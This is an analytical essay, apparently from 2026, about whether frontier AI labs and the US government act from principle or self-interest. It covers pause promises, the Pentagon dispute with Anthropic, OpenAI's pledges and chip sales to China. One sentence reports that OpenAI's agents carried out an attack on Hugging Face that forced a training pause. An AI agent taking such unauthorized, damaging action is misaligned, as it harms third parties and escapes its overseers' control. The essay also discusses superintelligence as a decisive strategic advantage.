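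In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. The next year Facebook proposed non-voting stock that would have let him give away more while keeping control, but it dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial. He still has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, so he can elect its directors and replace any who displease him. This weakens his promise that independent directors will approve Meta's safety criteria. He holds that power alone, and Meta has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust.

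Musk has moved furthest from formal constraints. He registered xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, within about three months of his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Benefit status is a weak constraint, because directors only have to consider the public purpose and usually only shareholders can sue if they don't. Dropping it gained him little freedom, so it is harder to see why a founder who valued the purpose would do it. SpaceX, his rocket company, later absorbed xAI and gave him stock with extra votes before listing its shares in June 2026.

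Altman has the weakest formal position of the four. Transformer reported that he was not taking shares in the restructured company, and he has no special votes. Formally, the foundation's board could dismiss him at any time. His influence depends on the loyalty of staff, investors and directors.

### Did a careful lab need commercial money?

OpenAI defends its restructuring by saying it had to raise capital and attract talent to advance its mission. Anthropic could give the same reason for its share sale, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

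The defence is convincing about the amount of money needed. Anthropic's computing commitments are nearly five times the assets of the largest charity in the United States, and that charity is rich only because it owns part of OpenAI. No donor could have kept a lab at the frontier in 2026. A government could have, but it would have wanted control in return.

The need to raise money is a less convincing reason for weakening the mission's legal protections. OpenAI raised billions of dollars under its profit caps, from investors who had accepted that the mission came first. In 2025 it had to keep the foundation in control, contrary to its original plan. Investors still valued it at $852 billion by the following spring, up from about $500 billion at the restructuring, so they evidently didn't need the foundation to give up control. We can't tell whether they would have paid as much with the profit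 caps in place, because OpenAI removed them.

Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will also accept having almost no say. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might value the stock lower because of the company's public benefit status, but the offer price was above the expected range. Investors may admire the mission, or they may expect it to cost them very little. Either way, labs in such demand could probably have bargained for stronger protections for their missions.

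The defence also rests on the assumption that labs have no control over the cost of frontier research. A lab needs $100 billion mainly because its rivals have $100 billion, and each big funding round gives the others a reason to seek a bigger one. If every lab had a tenth as much, their relative positions would be the same. No single lab could have lowered spending across the field, since Google could pay for its research out of advertising profits. Labs therefore have a reason to seek a joint limit on spending rather than keep outbidding each other.

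Commercial funding also limits how cautious even a careful lab can be. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Many researchers fear that a race could get out of control because of this same feedback loop. The trust could appoint directors who would hold that work back, but those directors would be going against the plan on which the company had just raised $81.3 billion.

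## What did the companies do when their principles were costly?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. The same day Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him three days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused within the week. Anthropic's decision to keep one principle after giving up another is easier to understand given that defying the Pentagon put revenue at risk, while a pause could have lost the company its place near the front of the race.

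### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, reposted by Jacobine (2026), Amodei opened his reply by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's terms still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

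The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement (DW). If so, it could have accepted both limits and given up little. The dispute was largely about who would decide what the limits meant. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", and Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026).

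The contract was small. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) puts it at $200 million, and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, so Anthropic stood to lose about 2% of a year's sales at most. The Pentagon's other threat, to label the company a supply-chain risk, was much more serious. Hegseth did so on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The exclusion also covers contractors working on those systems, so Anthropic could lose customers that had no dispute with it.

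The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for its decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because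 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

The unselfish explanation for the refusal is that Amodei meant what he said. A month earlier, he had written that democracies should not use AI for mass surveillance at home. His investors don't seem to have pushed him to refuse. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, says that some of them complained he ignored advice from experienced technology executives, even about the clash with the Pentagon.

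The most obvious selfish explanation is reputation. Claude went to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, and Huxiu puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $60 billion by September. But most of its revenue growth came from businesses buying coding tools, and in February Amodei could not have known how far the government would go. Anthropic's decision is therefore still some evidence of what it was willing to lose, even if the company later benefited.

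A desire for power could also explain Anthropic's refusal. Pentagon officials called Amodei a liar with a God complex, but they had a reasonable complaint that a supplier wanted a say in how an elected government used what it had bought. Anthropic replied that it understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Someone who wanted to control AI himself might well have refused to give Hegseth that say. But a man who cared mainly about power would also have had good reason to stay close to the world's strongest military. On balance, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, but much weaker evidence about whether Amodei wants control.

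The refusal may not have changed much in practice. Within hours of the deadline, Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement for classified work, which he said had similar limits.

### The promise to pause

The promise that Anthropic dropped that week dated from 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment until it could. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in those circumstances.

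Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that rule with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with some outside review, and an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Semafor, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is apt but awkward for the company, because Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to get free, and a promise to pause is likewise useful because it binds a company when it wants to continue.

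Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A humanitarian could agree, reasoning that a less careful lab would otherwise lead. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this by supposing roughly an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic wins the race and 60% if anyone else does. On those odds, stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone horrified by the remaining 20%.

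Anthropic already knew about the competition when it made the promise in September 2023. ChatGPT had been out for ten months, and OpenAI had released GPT-4. A commitment to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and that reason would mainly be competition from rivals. If rivals' progress is grounds for dropping the commitment, then it applied only when it was hardly needed.

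The complaint about regulation is stronger, but it has limits. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic could reply that none of those laws would make its rivals pause with it.

The selfish explanation is that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping its promise as its models improved, and that a duty to stop training is hard to justify to investors. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments. Anthropic deserves a little credit for changing the policy openly, but the old policy tied a pause to conditions written down in advance. Amodei (2026) still says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody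 could build AI safely, but only Anthropic can decide whether that condition has been met.

### The six-week delay

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). He also said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

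*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists other steps that may have been greater sacrifices. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later ones.

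Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median result was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the training run that starts in January should begin with better methods than a November run would have had.

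The 14-day wait looks more useful. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

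In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was scathing about Amodei's plans. He had earlier compared them to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new figures, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

These estimates measure the delay's effect on the technology, but a test of motives depends on how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the delay takes away half its lead in the market, where customers compare the models they can buy today, but much less of its lead in research. So although only Amodei's description makes the delay sound like a sacrifice, it is compatible with Lifland's estimate.

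Investors do not seem to have thought the delay would be costly. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion to its value. Other news may have contributed, but *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares were already up about 8% in early trading on the announcement, after falling below the offer price the week before. The timing also suited the company, which had completed its share sale 11 days earlier, so any alarm about a late model could no longer reduce what it raised.

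Amodei's theory makes the delay still harder to interpret. He argues in the same essay that responsible practices attract talented staff. When recruits accept a job because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies much more interested in copying it. This may be a good way to improve the industry, but it also means that Anthropic expects to recover part of what it gives up by being cautious, so CSET would call the loss a reducible cost. Amodei writes that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances have forced its decision.

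Some readers doubt that the delay was real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, though Anthropic has made it somewhat easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, whatever other labs did. Anthropic kept that promise, and the evaluators, from the nonprofit METR, could presumably notice a fake delay.

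METR also published an estimate in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The finding was embarrassing for Anthropic because it was calling for a slowdown, though it may have been welcome to people about to buy the company's shares.

OpenAI also paused its model training for a time. Altman said an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents in July had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after a public embarrassment is weaker evidence of principle than one nobody demanded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's earlier promise was predictable,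 but the company dropped it in February.

In February the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense, but by November it was delaying a model and holding back releases without any agreement from its rivals. Evidently a leading lab can exercise some restraint on its own, though nobody has tried to find out how much.

### Two promises at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Less than a year later, both had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that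 managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

This promise should have become easier to keep. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if that power grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of the new total. A company short of chips could reasonably have spread the work over the four years, but it is hard to see how OpenAI would have provided the rest of the computing power after closing the team.

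OpenAI said that its other research groups would continue the work, and Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do". The most charitable explanation is that people disagreed about what counted, since research that makes today's products safer may also help with superintelligence. A less charitable one is that chips used for alignment research could not be used for products or for training the next model. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he made his complaint when he left OpenAI, and others confirmed its substance.

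The other promise, in OpenAI's Charter, was to step aside for a careful rival that neared AGI first. For years OpenAI had no occasion to keep it, because nobody was close. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier labs, said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". If the companies are right, the promise was about to matter, but Euronews reported that same year that OpenAI had dropped it.

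OpenAI would have had some good reasons not to keep the promise. The Charter was written for a situation in which one project pulls ahead, but several labs are now almost level, and it is unclear which of them OpenAI should help. If two leading labs joined forces, they might also face problems under competition law, and they would concentrate power in a way the Charter warned against. But OpenAI could have rewritten the promise to deal with these problems, for example by setting out what evidence would convince it that a rival was safer. Self-interest is a simpler explanation, since keeping the promise might have meant winding down OpenAI's main business.

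When OpenAI's board considered merging with Anthropic in November 2023, nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, so the merger would have been closer to a rescue than to keeping this promise.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google is the only company here that gave up business over several years for a principle it later abandoned. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. That autumn it also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

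In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". This is Amodei's argument for an entente, and a person could sincerely come to believe it after watching Russia invade Ukraine or China build up its forces. The deletion was a reversal for Hassabis. According to TIME, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance.

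The selfish explanation is that rivals were selling AI to the armed forces and Google wanted its share. Google didn't need the money, since Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024 and could have gone without military contracts indefinitely. Financially, it had a much easier choice than Anthropic, which was losing money when it defied the Pentagon a year later. The comparison is imperfect because Google gave up a broad ban on weapons, while Anthropic defended two narrow limits and was glad to do other military work. A company could agree with Anthropic's position in 2026 and still consider Google's old pledge too strict.

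### What insiders say

Some insiders have left in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the resignation alongside the view of Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. The two seem to agree that the technology could kill everyone, but they differ over whether a person who thinks so should keep working at a lab that is building it.

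By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because someone in his job sees both what the company finds and what it decides to do about it. But "broken" describes how the organisation works, and a lab can be badly run even if its leaders are sincere.

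Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, went further on 8 October and urged the staff who care most about safety to leave the frontier labs. It is uncertain whether that would help, because the labs would lose some credibility and talent, but colleagues who worry less would then make the decisions. Bengio also runs a nonprofit laboratory that might hire some of those who leave. Staff who move often go to another frontier lab. Huxiu counts 44 people who left OpenAI for Anthropic and nine who went the other way, which suggests that insiders think better of Anthropic, or that it offered them better prospects before its share sale.

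On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cite the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to go faster. The centre's director, Hendrycks, has advised Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

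The charge of racing is accurate by the company's own account, since faster AI research is central to its business plan. The company's general answer, in Amodei's essay 12 days later, is that a leading company can raise the others' standards, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires. If that is right, the signers and the company's defenders are partly answering different questions, and neither answer reveals much about motives.

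### The cases together

| Case | Cost of keeping the principle | What the company did | Best unselfish explanation | Best selfish explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | A $200 million contract and many possible customers | Kept them | Believed that the uses were wrong | Reputation, or a wish to keep control |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Its place in the race | Dropped it | Less careful labs would overtake it | The promise had become expensive |
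| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Six weeks on one model | Delayed without a known incident | More time for security and alignment | Good publicity at a low price |
| OpenAI's 20% for alignment, 2023 | Chips for products and new models | Closed the team within a year | Moved the work to other groups | Products came first |
| OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival, 2018 | Possibly its main business | Dropped it | No single rival was clearly ahead | Would not give up the lead |
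| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Military contracts | Kept it for almost seven years, then dropped it | Democracies need AI for defence | Rivals were winning the business |

In these cases the companies were more willing to give up revenue than their position in the race. Anthropic risked losing customers over a principle, and Google turned down military work for years. No company kept a promise that might have let a rival get far ahead. This pattern is some evidence against greed as the main motive, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't distinguish a power-seeker from a frightened idealist, because both would protect their position first. The training delay is the only real case of a company giving up ground in the race, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic lost very little.

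Six cases from three companies are a small sample, and a biased one, because journalists report broken promises much more reliably than kept ones. If labs kept 90 promises out of 100, and the press covered all ten failures but only five of the successes, readers would see 15 cases and conclude that labs break two-thirds of their promises.

The table also favours companies that promised little. Half of its rows concern Anthropic, largely because Anthropic has made many public commitments that people can check. xAI, which quietly gave up its benefit status, is missing. Including other cases would change the impression again. In September, for instance, OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Huxiu reports that Altman said a listing would be unwise while safety and alignment work remained unfinished. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later. On that decision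 OpenAI looks more cautious, unless it had undisclosed commercial reasons to wait.

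## Is the United States government seeking security or dominance?

The labs like to say that democracies must lead in AI, while officials in Washington more often say that America must dominate. A government that only wanted to be safe might talk and act in much the same way, even though calling for dominance sounds like an open admission of wanting power.

### Wanting to be safe and wanting to be on top

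Realist scholars of international relations start from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Defensive realists think that states act "primarily to prevent threats to their survival" (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Such a state has reason to stop gathering power once it feels safe, because more power would frighten its neighbours into joining forces against it.

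Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think a state can't feel safe while any other state is strong. It doesn't know what its rivals intend, and a friendly rival may have a hostile government next year, so it tries to become stronger than all of them. In this theory, too, states seek power out of fear, but realists disagree about how much power a fearful state will seek.

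From the outside, a state seeking security is hard to tell from one seeking dominance because of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both arm. Suppose the United States builds data centres to defend its power grid against hackers. The same data centres could train a model that attacks China's grid. Chinese officials can't see which use American officials intend, so they build data centres too, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. The problem is worse with AI than with older weapons because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

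The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage nearly removes the difference between seeking security and seeking dominance. In an ordinary arms race, a defensive state can settle for being about as strong as its rival. But if the first country with superintelligence could disarm all the others, rough equality would last only until one of them built it, and even a state that wanted only safety would have to try to build it first.

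That reasoning depends on superintelligence giving its owner such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the gain in military strength would have to be sudden, or rivals would keep pace, and that it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate isn't at anyone's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outcome a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from lesser advantages, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure but leave its missiles working. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that wants only to be safe has much less reason to race.

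### The security case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build it first, but he also worries about losing control of it. He argues that a country with a large lead can slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, and still finish first.

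Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes six months of extra work. If the United States is 12 months ahead of China, it can do all the work and still win by six months. If it is two months ahead, it must either skip most of the work or lose by four months. So someone who fears AI itself could still want to keep chips from China and speed up at home.

But someone has to be able to use the lead to slow down. According to Amodei, the leading American labs are so close together that even with a 12-month national lead, none could pause for six months without falling behind the others. The government would have to make them all pause. The lead may also shrink as the United States tries to widen it, if China responds by speeding up.

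The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote the following month that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. They thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

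Hendrycks and colleagues give the most general version of the security view, writing that competition between states comes "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to safeguard national interests. They assume this about states in general and don't test it against American policy. Their own examples suggest that fear can be dangerous too. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to a strategic monopoly, so a country that wanted safety would be unwise to seek such a monopoly.

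Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the security case but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought they could win. Even success might not protect what Americans wanted to defend, because the people in control of the system would have unprecedented power at home.

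Rendall and colleagues think there are reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. One is that leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who dismiss it have no security reason to race towards it.

### The language of dominance

The Trump administration has repeatedly described dominance as a goal of its AI policy. When Trump signed an order in April 2025 on teaching schoolchildren about AI, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the aim was "to maintain America's global dominance in this technological revolution". That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, with the tagline "Winning the Race". The plan's opening sentence describes a race to achieve "global dominance", and the next says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. In June 2026 the White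 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on another order promised that the United States would continue "to dominate globally".

These statements are weak evidence of a wish to rule other countries. Politicians talk as readily about dominating markets as battlefields, and a classroom programme has little to do with overpowering China. In his first week back in office, Trump signed an order that made it policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A defensive realist could accept all three purposes while objecting to the word "dominance".

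Comparisons with the atomic bomb can also mislead. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that refers to "a race for global technology dominance", according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, likened the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. But ExecutiveGov describes a platform that will link supercomputers and data to produce scientific models and support robotic laboratories. Such a platform is closer to the Tool AI that Aguirre recommends than to the crash programme that the commission wanted.

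In autumn 2026 the government officially adopted the term "superintelligence", but not the goal of building it. An order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. That definition is broad enough to cover software that recommends films.

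On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead it suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter. But so far the force looks more like a coordinating committee than a Manhattan Project. A programme to build superintelligence would need money, computers and a mandate to use them, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

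### What each aim predicts

A government's actions are better evidence of its aims than the words it uses, if different aims would lead it to act differently. Commercial and diplomatic aims should be considered alongside security and dominance, because governments also want exports and agreements.

| Decision | To be safe | To reach superintelligence first | To gain sales and agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
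| Advanced chips for China | Restrict those that could threaten the United States | Restrict all that would help China catch up | Sell, and use permission to buy as a bargaining chip |
| A state programme to build superintelligence | Only if a rival seems likely to build it first | Yes, as soon as possible | No, leave AI to companies |
| Speed of American labs | Slow them when the lead is large enough | Keep them going at almost any risk | Let the market decide |

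Washington's chip policy is better evidence of whether it seeks security or dominance than the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic is. Any government would want to use its military's tools without restrictions, whichever of the two it sought.

### Selling chips to the rival

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, a policy that fits both offensive and defensive realism. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies and must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Taken alone, that goal fits offensive realism. But the administration said it feared the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, which would worry a defensive state just as much.

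Trump's policy fits neither explanation so well. In 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and then allowed them after the company's chief executive lobbied him. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). In December Trump also approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

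The rule that followed in January 2026 requires buyers to screen their own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that the chips must not go to military uses, that the American government takes up to 25% of the revenue, and that China may import no more than half as many chips as American customers buy. That import limit is generous for a supposed opponent in a race.

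Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale to China of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to figures released by a House committee (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). Four firms on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military were to get 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The department replied that its rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. However, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

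Most of these chips have probably not reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped without explaining why (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026)). Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. But the approvals are better evidence of what Washington wanted, because deliveries also depended on Nvidia and Beijing.

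A government bent on reaching superintelligence first would not have approved those sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The government must have had some other aim. That aim was probably not revenue, since the government's 25% share of the price of all 879,000 chips would be about $6.6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of a year's federal spending. The chip makers would gain much more, so helping them is a likely aim. Diplomacy is another. When the H20 ban ended, some people who wanted a harder line on China suspected that Trump wanted concessions in trade talks, and American industry also needs Chinese rare earths.

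The administration can reply that the sales make the United States stronger. Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia have less reason to help a domestic competitor, and Washington could later threaten to cut them off. Administration officials also doubt that export controls work. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed the controls had failed, whether the company had managed without the best American chips or smuggled them in. The chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees disagree. After a classified briefing in April 2026, they said that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

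Dependence takes time to give the seller power, though. The strategy works if the contest lasts for decades, because the seller can cut off the supply when it chooses. But if superintelligence is two years away, the buyer will already have used the chips to train its models by then. Lutnick's argument therefore makes sense only for someone who doesn't expect the race to end soon.

The administration has also not allowed China to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. By selling China the older chip and withholding the newer ones, the United States may be trying to make money while staying ahead. This is much closer to seeking the general technological advantage that Katzke and Futerman described than to running an all-out race.

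### Officials who disagree about AI itself

Some of the officials who favoured selling chips had said they didn't expect AGI soon. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because no leading model had pulled away from the others. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Progress in 2026 has made their view much harder to defend, but it helps explain what the White House did in December 2025. If AI is an industry like any other and nobody is about to pull away, the contest is for market share, and selling American chips to China takes sales from Chinese companies.

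Other officials believe in the feedback loop. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said in early 2025 that he expected extremely capable systems within a few years, quite possibly during Trump's term. Mast told his committee in January 2026 that AI "works to improve other AI", so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). For someone who believes this, a small advantage given away today could become a huge one later. So Mast and Sacks could disagree about every shipment even if they care equally about American security.

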